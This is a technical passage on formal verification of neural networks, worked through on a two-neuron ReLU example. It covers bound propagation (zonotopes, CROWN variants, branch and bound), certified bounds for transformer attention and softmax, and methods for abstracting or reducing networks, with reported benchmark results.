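Zonotopes preserve dependence on the inputs even through an unstable neuron. A zonotope writes every value as a constant plus multiples of noise symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. Values that depend on the same input contain the same symbol. In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2, so the neurons receive e1 + e2 and e1 − e2. Zonotopes compute weighted sums of such expressions exactly.

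For an unstable neuron with input z in [l, u], the method needs straight lines above and below the ReLU. The graph of the ReLU starts at the point (l, 0), stays flat until z = 0, and rises to (u, u). It bends upwards, so the straight line between its endpoints lies on or above it everywhere. That line rises by u over a distance of u − l and is zero at z = l, which gives

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

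The parallel line through the origin, uz/(u − l), lies on or below the graph because its slope is between 0 and 1. The two lines enclose a band of height −ul/(u − l). A zonotope represents the neuron's output as the line midway between them plus a new noise symbol that covers half the height in each direction.

With l = −2 and u = 2, the slope is 1/2 and the height is 1. This gives

h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2,

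h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2.

In the sum, e2 cancels, leaving y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2, which has the range [−1, 3]. The upper bound is tighter than with intervals, but the lower bound is looser because the band extends below zero and the ReLU does not. A tool that runs both analyses can intersect the two ranges to get [0, 3].

A theorem in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* appears to contradict this by ranking intervals with symbols above plain zonotopes for fully connected ReLU networks. The zonotopes in that comparison follow a cruder rule, which replaces an unstable neuron with the interval [0, u] and discards its link to the inputs. Under that rule, they also give [0, 4] here. Even with this rule, zonotopes have an advantage at max pooling, which outputs the largest of several values. For the maximum of 2 + e1 + e2 and 2 + e1 − e2, the paper gets [1, 4] using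 zonotopes with symbols and [0, 4] using intervals with symbols.

### Lines substituted back to the input

DeepPoly and CROWN are two names for the same analysis. It bounds each neuron's output with one line above and one below, both functions of the neuron's input. For an unstable neuron, the upper line is the one just derived. The lower line can be αz for any slope α between 0 and 1. The usual rule sets α to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise.

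The analysis then works backwards from the output. It starts with y = h1 + h2 and replaces each neuron with one of its lines. For an upper bound on y, a neuron with a positive coefficient gets its upper line, and a neuron with a negative coefficient gets its lower line. Here both coefficients are positive, so

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

With slope 0, both lower lines are zero, so y ≥ 0 and the full bounds on y are [0, 3]. The remaining error comes from the upper lines. At the point (1, 0), both neurons receive 1 and output 1, but each upper line gives 1.5.

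A verifier can also work forwards, computing a lower and an upper formula in the input variables for every neuron. Neurify, the successor of ReluVal, does this with the two parallel lines of the zonotope, so it again gives [−1, 3] here. Working backwards lets more terms cancel. Suppose a network has the outputs p = h1 + h2 and q = h1, and the property concerns p − q. Neurify's formulas give p ≤ x1 + 2 and q ≥ (x1 + x2)/2, so its upper bound on p − q is (x1 − x2)/2 + 2, which can reach 3. The backward method first simplifies p − q to h2, then finds its exact maximum, 2.

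A verifier should treat the property it checks as part of the network. In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) add the property as one more linear layer, so the tool bounds the difference between two class scores directly instead of comparing their separate ranges.

In deeper networks, the lines depend on l and u, which the tool has to compute first. Luna begins with a fast interval pass. It then runs a backward pass from each layer that still has unstable neurons to tighten their ranges, and finally runs one from the output. Tighter ranges make some neurons stable and bring the lines closer to the ReLU for the others. The CROWN-IBP variant skips the backward passes from the middle layers, which makes it faster but less precise.

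### Choosing the slopes

Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a correct lower line, but the best choice depends on the property being verified. α-CROWN adjusts the slopes iteratively. At each step, it computes the bound and how it changes with each slope, then moves all the slopes slightly in the direction that tightens the bound. Any slope that falls below 0 or rises above 1 is reset to that limit. Every intermediate result is a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time.

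For y = h1 + h2, the upper bound is 3 for any slopes of the lower lines, because it uses only the upper lines. The lower bound is −2 if both slopes are 1, −1 if both are 1/2, and 0 if both are 0.

A lower slope affects an upper bound when a coefficient is negative. For h1 − h2, the backward pass gives

h1 − h2 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 − α(x1 − x2).

With α = 1, the right-hand side can reach 3. With any α from 0 to 1/2, its maximum is 2, which the network reaches at (1, 1). LeCates and Wu store separate slopes for the upper and lower bounds for this reason. The search may not find the best slopes, because the problem is not convex.

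### Splitting into cases

No choice of slopes can prove that y is at most 2, so a complete tool has to split the problem into cases. Branch and bound does this, bounding each case and splitting again wherever the bound is too loose.

The simplest way to tighten the bound is to cut the input square into smaller squares. In a small square with side s at the corner (1, 1), the first neuron is active, but the second is still unstable because the line x1 = x2 runs through the corner. The upper bound on y there is 2 + s/2. Enough cuts will therefore prove that y is at most 2.01, but no finite number will prove that it is at most 2.

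*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) describes the same problem in a network that outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. Intervals give an upper bound of 2, symbolic intervals give 3/2, and repeatedly halving an input's range always leaves the bound above 1. The paper's tool, DCut, cuts the input set along the line where an unstable neuron changes state, and proves the exact bound of 1 after one cut. On the ACAS Xu networks, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal.

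Most current tools split on the state of a neuron. In the running example, suppose the tool first splits on h1. If h1 is inactive, y equals h2, whose upper line never exceeds 2. If h1 is active, it equals x1 + x2, and

y ≤ x1 + x2 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1,

which is still 3 at (1, 1). The bound for the whole problem therefore stays at 3. A second split, on h2, leads to the same three cases as in Duan and colleagues' method, and the upper bound in each is 2.

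These upper bounds never used the fact that each case covers only part of the square. Other bounds require it. When both neurons are active, y = 2·x1, which falls to −2 over the whole square but never below 0 in the triangle where the case applies. β-CROWN, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2021, brings the split conditions into the formula with multipliers. In this triangle x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 are both at least zero, so subtracting any non-negative multiples of them from y gives a valid lower bound:

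y ≥ 2·x1 − β1(x1 + x2) − β2(x1 − x2).

With β1 = β2 = 1, everything on the right cancels and the bound is 0, which is exact. The tool adjusts the multipliers the same way it adjusts the slopes, without solving a separate linear program for every case.

People often ask a series of similar questions about one network, for example when they search for the largest distance at which a classification is robust. Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, reuse part of the work from one question in the next. When the verifier rules out a combination of neuron states, it records the combination as a conflict. Suppose it finds that y cannot exceed 2 with both neurons active. This conflict remains valid for any subset of the inputs and for a stricter condition such as y > 3, but not for y > 1.5, because y can exceed 1.5 with both neurons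 active.

Elsaleh and colleagues prove in general that a conflict remains valid if the old question also allowed every input and forbidden output that the new one allows. A SAT solver checks each new case against the stored conflicts and can reject the case or work out the state of another neuron. In the verifier Marabou, the method made three kinds of repeated analysis up to 1.9 times faster.

### The cost of one pass

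The table shows how the counts of arithmetic operations and stored numbers grow for a network with d inputs, L hidden layers of n neurons each, and one output. It leaves out constant factors and the memory for the weights. In the worst case, every neuron is unstable.

| Method | Range of y in the example | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 4] | dn + Ln² | d + n |
| Formulas in the inputs, carried forwards | [−1, 3] | Ldn² | dn |
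| Zonotopes | [−1, 3] | Ldn² + L²n³ | dn + Ln² |
| Lines substituted back, for all layers | [0, 3] | Ldn² + L²n³ | dn + n² + Ln |

An interval pass multiplies each weight by a bound, so it takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Expressing each neuron's bounds as formulas in the d inputs requires d coefficients per formula, which multiplies the work by d. A zonotope starts with d noise symbols and gains one for each unstable neuron, so by the last layer every neuron may have d + Ln coefficients. A backward pass from one layer multiplies an n by n matrix by the weights of every earlier layer, and the tool repeats this for all L layers.

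For a network with 784 inputs and ten layers of 1,000 neurons, interval propagation takes about ten million multiplications for each of the lower and upper bounds. Substitution from every layer takes about fifty billion. Both figures grow polynomially, and the larger one consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute quickly. If few neurons are unstable, less computation is needed, because zonotopes gain fewer symbols and the backward passes need fewer rows. A single backward pass from the output, as in CROWN-IBP, takes only about as much computation as an interval pass.

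α-CROWN repeats the backward analysis at every step of its search, so 20 steps take at least 20 times as long. To adjust the slopes for all layers together, it also has to keep the intermediate matrices, which can require memory on the order of L²n² + Ldn. Branch and bound repeats the analysis for every case. With k unstable neurons there can be 2ᵏ cases, and this exponential factor, rather than the cost of one pass, is what usually prevents a complete answer.

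### Products and softmax in attention

A fully connected layer multiplies variable quantities only by fixed weights. Attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different tokens, also multiplies variable quantities by each other. For each token, the model computes a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The product of one token's query with another token's key gives a score. The softmax function turns the scores s1, s2, … into positive attention weights that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(sj) by the sum of all the exponentials. The output is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights. Queries, keys, values and attention weights all vary with the input, so both factors vary when queries are multiplied by keys and when attention weights are multiplied by values.

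Linear bounds for a product follow from the signs of its factors. If x lies in [a, b] and y in [c, d], then (x − a)(y − c) cannot be negative, and neither can (x − a)(d − y). Multiplying out gives

cx + ay − ac ≤ xy ≤ dx + ay − ad.

*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) describes how verifiers apply these planes to queries and keys, then substitute the formulas for both so that the bound depends only on the input.

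Keeping the symbols helps less with products than with sums. For x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the product of x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 is x1² − x2², which lies between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives [−4, 4]. After substitution, the linear lower bound on the product becomes −4·x1 − 4, which falls to −8 and is therefore looser than the interval bound of −4. In an exact expansion, the mixed terms x1·x2 and −x1·x2 cancel, but a linear formula cannot contain such terms.

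Softmax adds another source of imprecision. Suppose a head (one unit of attention) reads two tokens with values 10 and 11, and both scores lie between −1 and 1. Each weight can then be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.88. The output is a weighted average whose weights sum to 1, so it must lie between 10 and 11. Interval bounds that treat the weights as independent give a range from about 2.5 to 18.5, because they allow both weights to be small or both to be large.

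Verifiers handle softmax in several ways. One approach bounds the exponential and the reciprocal with lines and treats the rest as a product. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) uses linear bounds for the multiplications and divisions, and carries them forwards through attention because this takes less computation than working backwards. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives curved bounds that are provably tighter than the earlier linear ones. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) writes all the softmax weights in terms of the same symbols, so a bound on the difference between two weights accounts for one falling as the other rises.

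### An exact bound for softmax

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, remove all the error from softmax when the verifier knows only a range for each score and a fixed number for each value. If one score rises while the others stay the same, the average moves steadily towards that token's value, so the extremes occur when every score is at one end of its range. With K tokens, this leaves 2ᴷ combinations. The average is largest when the tokens with the highest values have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest. After sorting the values, the method therefore only has to try K + 1 cut-off points, and the total time grows as K log K. For the two tokens above, it gives exact bounds of 10.12 and 10.88.

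Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi added the method to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on image classifiers with a single attention layer or block. The percentages are the shares of images the verifier proved robust when every pixel could change by up to ε.

| Task and model | ε | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 and 1, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Digits 0 and 1, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
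| All ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing), full block | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |

The digit figures cover only images that the model classified correctly, whereas the clothing figure includes misclassified images as failures. The clothing model classified about 71 per cent of images correctly, so most of its correct classifications remained unproved. It has four attention heads and represents each token by 32 numbers. For the full block, the tool computes both bounds for each competing class and uses the better one.

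On small attention blocks, Vertex-Softmax took 0.03 to 0.07 seconds per case, while α-CROWN took 1.5 to 3.7 seconds. Vertex-Softmax often proved at least as many cases, but α-CROWN did better on a block with a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output.

Any tighter bound must use information beyond the score ranges, such as which scores cannot all be high at once or which tokens have values that fall as their scores rise. None of the experiments used a deep transformer with many interacting blocks.

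### Bounding a whole attention head at once

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, keeps the links between scores, weights and values by treating an attention head as one optimisation problem. The method introduces a variable for every product of two varying quantities, such as part of a query and part of a key, or an attention weight and the change in its token. It arranges these variables in a matrix and requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of actual products meets. A solver then finds the largest output that the conditions allow. The links limit how far the solver can combine a high weight with a value that the token has only when its weight is low.

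The tests covered all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 blocks of 12 heads and 768 numbers per token. Ataei measured each bound's error as its distance above the true maximum, or above the highest value found by search where the true maximum was unknown. When the query stayed fixed, CROWN's error was 4.4 to 4.7 times that of the new method, and α-CROWN's was 3.8 to 4 times. When the query varied too, CROWN's error was 7.8 times the new method's for changes of 0.1 per cent of a token vector's length, and 22 times for changes of 1 per cent. At 1 per cent, CROWN's error was more than twice the range over which the output was known to move, while the new method's was about a tenth of that range.

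The better bounds take much longer to compute. For a head that reads five tokens and has a varying query, CROWN took 0.01 to 0.02 seconds, while the new method took a median of 22 seconds. With 13 tokens, the new method's median was 382 seconds. Each result also covers only one head and changes to that head's direct inputs, so it does not prove that GPT-2's predictions are robust.

Ataei's explanation for the difference applies to bound propagation in general. A tool that relaxes one operation at a time adds up the worst case of each operation, even if no single input produces them all. For example, x1² + x2² is at most 1 for any point in a disc of radius 1, but bounding each square separately gives 2, because each can reach 1 on its own. In GPT-2 small, the layer normalisation that rescales each token involves a similar sum over 768 coordinates, which this approach overestimates by a factor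 of 767. Better slopes do not remove this error. On the GPT-2 heads, running α-CROWN for 20 to 500 steps changed the typical comparison with the new method by less than 0.1 per cent.

The losses are larger for a whole block than for one head. Ataei subtracted the linear part of a GPT-2 block's behaviour and ran CROWN on the remainder, for changes of at most 0.2 per cent to one token. The sum of the worst cases for each operation was a median of 140 times the true second-order maximum, and CROWN's bound was higher still. Ataei's method handles one head at a time and has not yet been extended through several layers, where these errors would accumulate.

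## Replacing groups of neurons with smaller summaries

Bound propagation simplifies what an analysis records about each neuron, but it keeps all the neurons. Another way to save work is to shrink the network and verify the smaller one. This can save a lot of work, because each unstable neuron can double the number of cases in branch and bound. *A Literature Review on Verification and Abstraction of Neural Networks* (Kanav, Křetínský and Rieder, 2025) covers ten years of such methods from the main formal verification conferences.

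Engineers compress networks to save memory and computing time, for example by deleting small weights or by training a small network to imitate a large one. In *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023) point out that a proof about the compressed network does not apply to the original without a formal link between them. Each reduction method therefore needs a theorem about how far the small network can differ from the large one, and in which direction.

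### Merging neurons without lowering the output

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, merge neurons so that the merged network's output is never lower than the original's for any input. If the merged network's output never exceeds a limit c, neither does the original's. The method assumes a single output y and a property of the form "y is at most c", but adding a few neurons at the end of a network converts many other properties into this form.

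The tool first sorts the hidden neurons by whether their outgoing weights are positive or negative, and by whether raising their values raises or lowers the final output. Most neurons in a trained network have outgoing weights of both signs, so the tool splits them into copies. A neuron with outgoing weights 3 and −2 becomes two neurons with the same incoming weights, one keeping the 3 and the other the −2. The tool then works backwards from the output, copying neurons again so that raising each copy's value either only raises or only lowers the final output. The network still computes the same function, but it may have four times as many hidden neurons.

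The tool can then merge any two neurons of the same kind in the same layer. If they raise the output, the merged neuron takes the larger of their two incoming weights from each neuron in the previous layer. If they lower it, the merged neuron takes the smaller. In both cases, it takes the sum of their two outgoing weights to each neuron in the next layer. Since there are only four kinds, repeated merging can reduce every hidden layer to four neurons or fewer.

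The proof is short. Suppose both neurons raise the output and have positive outgoing weights a and b to some neuron in the next layer. Let their incoming weights be pᵢ and qᵢ, and let uᵢ be the values from the previous layer. These values come from ReLUs, so they are never negative, and

Σ max(pᵢ, qᵢ)·uᵢ ≥ Σ pᵢ·uᵢ.

The same holds with qᵢ on the right. A ReLU's output never decreases when its input increases, so the merged neuron's value m is at least as large as both original values, v1 and v2. The next layer then receives (a + b)·m, which is at least a·v1 + b·v2, and a larger value at that layer means a larger output. The other three kinds work the same way with some of the signs reversed.

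The proof fails if the inputs can be negative, as they can in the two-neuron example. Direct merging of h1 and h2 would give 2·ReLU(x1 + x2), which is 0 at (1, −1), where the network outputs 2. The remedy is to shift the inputs. With x1' = x1 + 1 and x2' = x2 + 1, both inputs lie in [0, 2], and

h1 = ReLU(x1' + x2' − 2), h2 = ReLU(x1' − x2').

Both neurons raise the output. The larger incoming weights are 1 and 1, and the outgoing weights add up to 2. The biases are −2 and 0, and the merged neuron takes the larger one, a rule that Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, state explicitly. The merged network is

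2·ReLU(x1' + x2'),

and its maximum is 8, at x1' = x2' = 2. This is a sound upper bound on y, but plain intervals give 4 and the true maximum is 2. The bound is loose because the merged neuron combines h1's positive weight on x2' with h2's higher bias, and neither original neuron has both.

### Refinement after a spurious counterexample

Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 3. A verifier finds that the merged network outputs 8 at (2, 2), which is (1, 1) in the original coordinates. The original network outputs 2 there, so the counterexample is spurious, meaning that it violates the property in the summary but not in the original network. The tool must then refine the summary, in this case by restoring h1 and h2.

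For larger networks, Elboher and colleagues use a loop that researchers had already developed for other kinds of systems, counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Merge neurons to get a small network.
2. Run a verifier on it. If the property holds, it also holds for the original, and the loop ends.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample, run the original network on the same input. If the original also violates the property, the counterexample is real and the loop ends.
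4. Otherwise, split a merged neuron and return to step 2.

The loop always ends if the verifier does, because enough splits restore the original network. With a complete verifier, the whole procedure is complete.

Which neuron the tool splits affects how many rounds the loop needs. In one example from the paper, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3), so the merged neuron has (4, −1). At the spurious counterexample (1, 0), the three neurons output 1, 4 and 2, while the merged neuron outputs 4. The tool scores each original neuron by multiplying the difference between its output and the merged neuron's by the largest difference between their incoming weights. The scores are 9, 0 and 4, so the tool separates the first neuron, which has the highest score, and leaves the other two merged.

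Elboher and colleagues added the loop to the verifier Marabou and tested it on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 hidden neurons each. Within 20 hours, Marabou solved 58 of 90 problems about the system's advice with the loop and 35 without it. For the problems solved both ways, the loop reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045. On 900 local robustness problems, the median time was 0.026 seconds with the loop and 15 seconds without it, but Marabou solved only 805 problems with the loop, compared with 893 without it. The loop can waste time on a long series of summaries that are all too coarse. The summaries can also be larger than the original networks. In the first test, those finally used to reach an answer averaged 385 neurons, compared with 310 in the originals including inputs and outputs, because of the initial copying.

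### Reusing work and choosing better merges

In the original loop, the verifier starts from scratch after every split. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, keep some of its earlier conclusions. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample exists while a merged neuron m is active, and the tool then splits m into v1 and v2, which both raise the output. Any counterexample with v1 and v2 both active would also make m active and give the merged network at least as high an output. This contradicts the earlier result, so the verifier can skip these cases. Either neuron alone is enough to make m active, so by the same argument the verifier could also skip cases where only one of them is active. The earlier result applies only where the verifier has made matching choices about the other neurons in both searches.

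On 1,080 ACAS Xu problems, this reduced the average number of search states from 7.2 to 5.6 and the number of timeouts from 125 to 102. The record-keeping took 82 seconds of an average running time of 885 seconds.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) changes the property as well as the network. In its example, the network has one input x between 20 and 21 and outputs 34x, which is at most 714. After merging, the output is 70x, between 1,400 and 1,470. If the property is that the output never exceeds 800, every input is a spurious counterexample. But merging has raised the output by at least 1,400 − 714 = 686, so the tool can raise the limit by the same amount, to 1,486. The merged network's output stays below this new limit, which proves the original property.

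However, the tool had to compute the bound of 714 on the original network first, and that bound already proves the property. The same is true in every case where raising the limit leads to a proof. Let l be the lower bound on the merged output and u the upper bound on the original output. The new limit is then c + l − u. The merged output is never below l, so it can stay within the new limit only if l ≤ c + l − u, which means u ≤ c.

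The improvement that Cohen and colleagues measured therefore probably comes from bound propagation on the original network. Their comparison of bounding methods fits this explanation. The new tool finished 397 ACAS Xu problems with plain intervals, the same number as the old tool, and 851 with symbolic bounds. On one of three digit-recognition networks, the new tool finished 529 problems and the old one finished 595.

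Liu and colleagues improve the merging itself in their tool NARv. They sort neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output, so the initial copying at most doubles the network. They also add an operation called freezing, which replaces a neuron with its upper bound if it raises the output and with its lower bound if it lowers the output. Freezing h2 in the example gives ReLU(x1 + x2) + 2, whose maximum is 4, half the bound from merging.

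At each step, NARv picks the neuron with the lowest estimated value and applies the operation with the smaller estimated loss. These estimates are rough. The estimate for merging leaves out the biases, so in the example both operations have an estimated loss of 1, although freezing gives a much better bound.

Liu and colleagues also found that the order of merges in neighbouring layers affects the resulting weights. Suppose v1 feeds only v3 and v2 feeds only v4, both with weight 1. If the tool merges v1 and v2 first, the merged neuron feeds v3 and v4 with weight 1 each, and merging v3 and v4 keeps a weight of 1. If the tool merges v3 and v4 first, v1 and v2 each feed the merged neuron with weight 1, and merging v1 and v2 gives a weight of 2. The tool therefore records which merges depend on earlier ones and undoes them in a valid order.

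The table gives the number of problems solved in each comparison. "Merging" is the 2019 loop with Marabou as its verifier, and NARv also uses Marabou here.

| New tool | Compared with | Problems | Time limit | New tool solved | Other tool solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | Marabou | 90 on ACAS Xu advice | 20 hours | 58 | 35 |
| Merging | Marabou | 900 on ACAS Xu robustness | 20 hours | 805 | 893 |
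| Residual reasoning | Merging | 1,080 on ACAS Xu | 2 hours | 978 | 955 |
| Tighter queries | Merging | About 900 on ACAS Xu robustness | 2 hours | 851 | 397 |
| Tighter queries | Merging | Robustness of three digit networks | 3 days | 1,823 | 1,221 |
| NARv | Merging | 900 on ACAS Xu robustness, largest perturbation | 1 hour | 886 | 327 |
| NARv | Marabou | 100 on one digit network | 10 hours | 95 | 69 |
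| NARv | Marabou | 48 on one colour-image network | 10 hours | 34 | 16 |

NARv is the only one of these tools with a clear advantage over Marabou on robustness problems, and the advantage is greatest on the hard ones. For the digit network, which has two layers of 256 neurons, NARv solved 20 of 25 problems at the largest perturbation, while Marabou solved 7. At the smallest perturbation both solved all 25, but Marabou was faster, averaging 60 seconds to NARv's 100. In the ACAS Xu row, NARv's final networks averaged 229 hidden neurons. Those of the 2019 loop had 684 or 884, depending on how it began merging, which is more than twice the size of the original networks.

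### Replacing nearly constant neurons with intervals

A neuron whose output hardly varies over the input set can be removed without a large error. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) compute an interval for each neuron's output and group the neurons whose intervals fit inside a narrow band, for example within 0.01 of zero. They delete the group, multiply each deleted neuron's interval by its outgoing weights, and add the results to the next layer's biases, which then become intervals.

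The method is sound because every deleted neuron's true value lies in its interval, so the weighted sum of these values lies in the interval added to the bias. The method works for any activation function that acts on each neuron separately, not only the ReLU.

In the example, h1 and h2 both range over [0, 2]. If the band is wide enough to include them, the tool deletes both and gives y the bias [0, 2] + [0, 2] = [0, 4]. The upper bound is half the one from merging, and there is also a lower bound. But the summary no longer depends on the input, so it is the same result that plain interval propagation gives.

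The error depends on how much each deleted neuron varies, not on how similar the neurons are. Two identical neurons that both range over [0, 2] add twice as much uncertainty as one. The method therefore works best for small input sets. Ladner and Althoff tested a ReLU network with six layers of 200 neurons on digit images. About 29 per cent of the neurons remained when each pixel could change by 0.001, and about 55 per cent remained when each could change by 0.005. These shares hardly changed when neurons had to stay within 0.0001 of zero to be deleted, rather than within 0.01, so almost all the deleted neurons were inactive or very close to it.

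On three other digit networks, with two to six layers of 256 neurons, only 5 to 15 per cent of the neurons remained, and the tool still proved robustness for all 100 test images. A wider band removes more neurons, but the tool then proves fewer images robust. With a band of 0.1 on either side, a network with sigmoid activations kept 24 per cent of its neurons, and the tool proved 69 per cent of the images robust. With a band of 0.005, the network kept 42 per cent, and the tool proved all the images robust.

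The tool reduces the network during the analysis. It uses a quick interval step to look one layer ahead, deletes neurons in that layer, and only then propagates its zonotopes, which take more computation, through the remaining neurons. A different input set generally needs a new reduction, but the reduced network stays valid for every subset of the original set, so branch and bound can reuse it when dividing the inputs.

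### Replacing a neuron with a combination of others

Even if no two neurons behave alike, one neuron's output may be close to a weighted sum of the outputs of several others. Chau and colleagues run sample inputs, usually training images, through a network and record every neuron's output. In each layer, their tool keeps some neurons as a basis and uses least squares to find the coefficients that best approximate each other neuron as a weighted sum of the basis neurons. It then deletes a neuron i outside the basis and adds αⱼ times its outgoing weights to those of each basis neuron j, where αⱼ is the coefficient for j.

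In the example, suppose all the samples have x2 = 0. On these inputs h1 equals h2, so the tool can replace h2 with 1·h1 and obtain

2·ReLU(x1 + x2).

The summary matches the network on every sample. But it gives 4 at (1, 1) and 0 at (1, −1), while the network outputs 2 at both points, so away from the samples the summary is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the network's output.

Chau and colleagues prove a limit on the error. Suppose that for every input in a set X, each deleted neuron differs from its replacement by at most ε. Then the output of a network with L layers changes by at most

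b·(1 − a^(L−1))/(1 − a), where a = λ(‖W‖ + η) and b = λ‖W‖ε.

Here λ is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for a ReLU), ‖W‖ is the largest norm of a weight matrix, and η limits the weight that the tool transfers from deleted neurons to the basis. Each layer multiplies the error from earlier layers by a and adds b. With a = 2 and seven layers, the error is at most 63b.

The theorem applies only to inputs in X, so if X is the list of samples, it proves nothing about any other image. To prove robustness, a tool would need a value of ε that holds over the whole input set, for example from bound propagation. Chau and colleagues found that, on unseen images, the replacement errors were mostly well below the largest error on the training images, although the errors for some neurons exceeded it.

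In digit networks with at least 400 neurons per layer, the tool removed 80 per cent of the neurons without a significant loss of test accuracy. It can also refine the smaller network by restoring deleted neurons when that network classifies an image differently from the original. Removing more neurons than necessary and then restoring some gave better accuracy than stopping earlier. These results come from test images, however, and proofs are much more demanding. According to Ladner and Althoff, an earlier method that clustered neurons by their behaviour on a dataset could remove only 10 to 20 per cent of the neurons when it had to guarantee an error bound.

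### Bisimulation

A reduction based only on the weights can give guarantees for all inputs. *Bisimulations for Neural Network Reduction* (Prabhakar, 2021) adapts bisimulation, a standard way to decide when two states of a system are interchangeable, to neurons. Two neurons are bisimilar if they have the same activation function, bias and incoming weights, after adding together the weights from neurons already in the same group. Merging bisimilar neurons does not change the network's output for any input.

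Trained networks rarely contain exact duplicates, so Prabhakar also allows the weights and biases to differ by up to δ. If the values in one layer are wrong by at most ε, then those in the next are wrong by at most aε + b. For ReLUs, a is the number of neurons in the earlier layer times the largest weight, and b is (g·v + 1)·δ. Here g is the number of groups in the earlier layer, and v is the largest value in that layer.

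In the example, h1 and h2 have weights 1 and −1 on x2, so δ = 2. The two inputs have size at most 1, so the error limit for the hidden layer is (2·1 + 1)·2 = 6, although h1 and h2 never differ by more than 2. The limit gets much worse with depth. With 100 neurons per layer and a largest weight of 0.1, a is 10, so an early error can grow a millionfold over six layers. Chau and colleagues also found that bisimulation preserved test accuracy less well than their own method. It removed up to 55 per cent of the neurons in the larger digit networks before accuracy fell significantly.

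*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) measures the error directly. It combines the original network and the smaller one into a single network that outputs the difference between them. A standard tool then bounds this difference over the whole input set.

This makes the earlier explanation of the example, "double x1 if it is positive, otherwise output zero", usable in a proof. The explanation's largest error is 1, at (0, 1) and (0, −1), and its maximum output is 2, so y is at most 3. However, the combined network is larger than the original, so analysing it is worthwhile mainly when someone has many questions that can then be answered with little computation using the small network.

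### Which properties carry over to the original

A property proved for every behaviour of an over-approximation also holds for the original network, but a violation found in the over-approximation may not occur in the original. The merged network of Elboher and colleagues over-approximates the original in only one direction. Its output is never lower than the original's, so it can only be used to prove upper bounds on the original's output.

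The table shows what a result about the summary implies about the original network's output y. For a network with interval biases, the result must hold for every output that the intervals allow. In the last column, e is a proved bound on the error over the whole input set.

| Result for the summary | Merged network | Network with interval biases | Network with error at most e |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most c for every input | y ≤ c | y ≤ c | y ≤ c + e |
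| At least c for every input | Nothing | y ≥ c | y ≥ c − e |
| Above c at one given input | Nothing | y > c at that input | y > c − e at that input |

Average accuracy is not a property of this kind, because it depends on how many inputs the network classifies correctly. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when its output is at least 1, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when x1 + x2 ≥ −1.5. The merged network is 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2) in the original coordinates, so it is correct on the entire square. The original network answers "yes" on only 5/16 of the square. It is correct there and on the 1/32 of the square where the correct answer is "no", so its accuracy is about 34 per cent, even though the merged network is a sound upper bound on its output y.

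A probability computed on the merged network gives at most a one-sided limit on the same probability for the original. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the merged network's output is at least 1 with probability 31/32. This is a valid upper limit for the original network, where the true probability is 5/16. A lower limit would require a summary that bounds y from below.

A property that compares outputs for different inputs can also hold for the merged network but not for the original. For example, the merged network's output never falls when x2 rises, but with x1 = 0, the original's output falls from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

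The same caution applies to internal activations, which are often what people want to know about in a circuit. The merged neuron is active everywhere except at one corner of the square, while h1 and h2 are each inactive on half of it. A summary can match the original's output perfectly and still have different internal values, so a claim about a particular neuron needs an argument that relates that neuron to some part of the summary. The merging proof shows, for example, that m is never smaller than v1 or v2, so if m is inactive, both of them are too.

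### Contracts for layers and modules

A summary can also describe a whole layer or a larger module. In a compositional proof, which checks a system one part at a time, such a summary is a contract. If the module's inputs satisfy the contract's assumption, its outputs satisfy the contract's guarantee. Two contracts can be chained if the guarantee of the first implies the assumption of the second. If someone later retrains one module, they only have to check that module's contract again.

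In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) build a proof from separate parts in this way, using Ladner and Althoff's intervals. For each layer, one rule shows that reducing the network keeps every output it allowed before. Chaining these steps shows that the final summary includes every behaviour of the original. Any suitable verifier can supply a separate proof that the summary has the required property, and an independent program can check both parts. The paper presents only a design, with no implementation or measurements.

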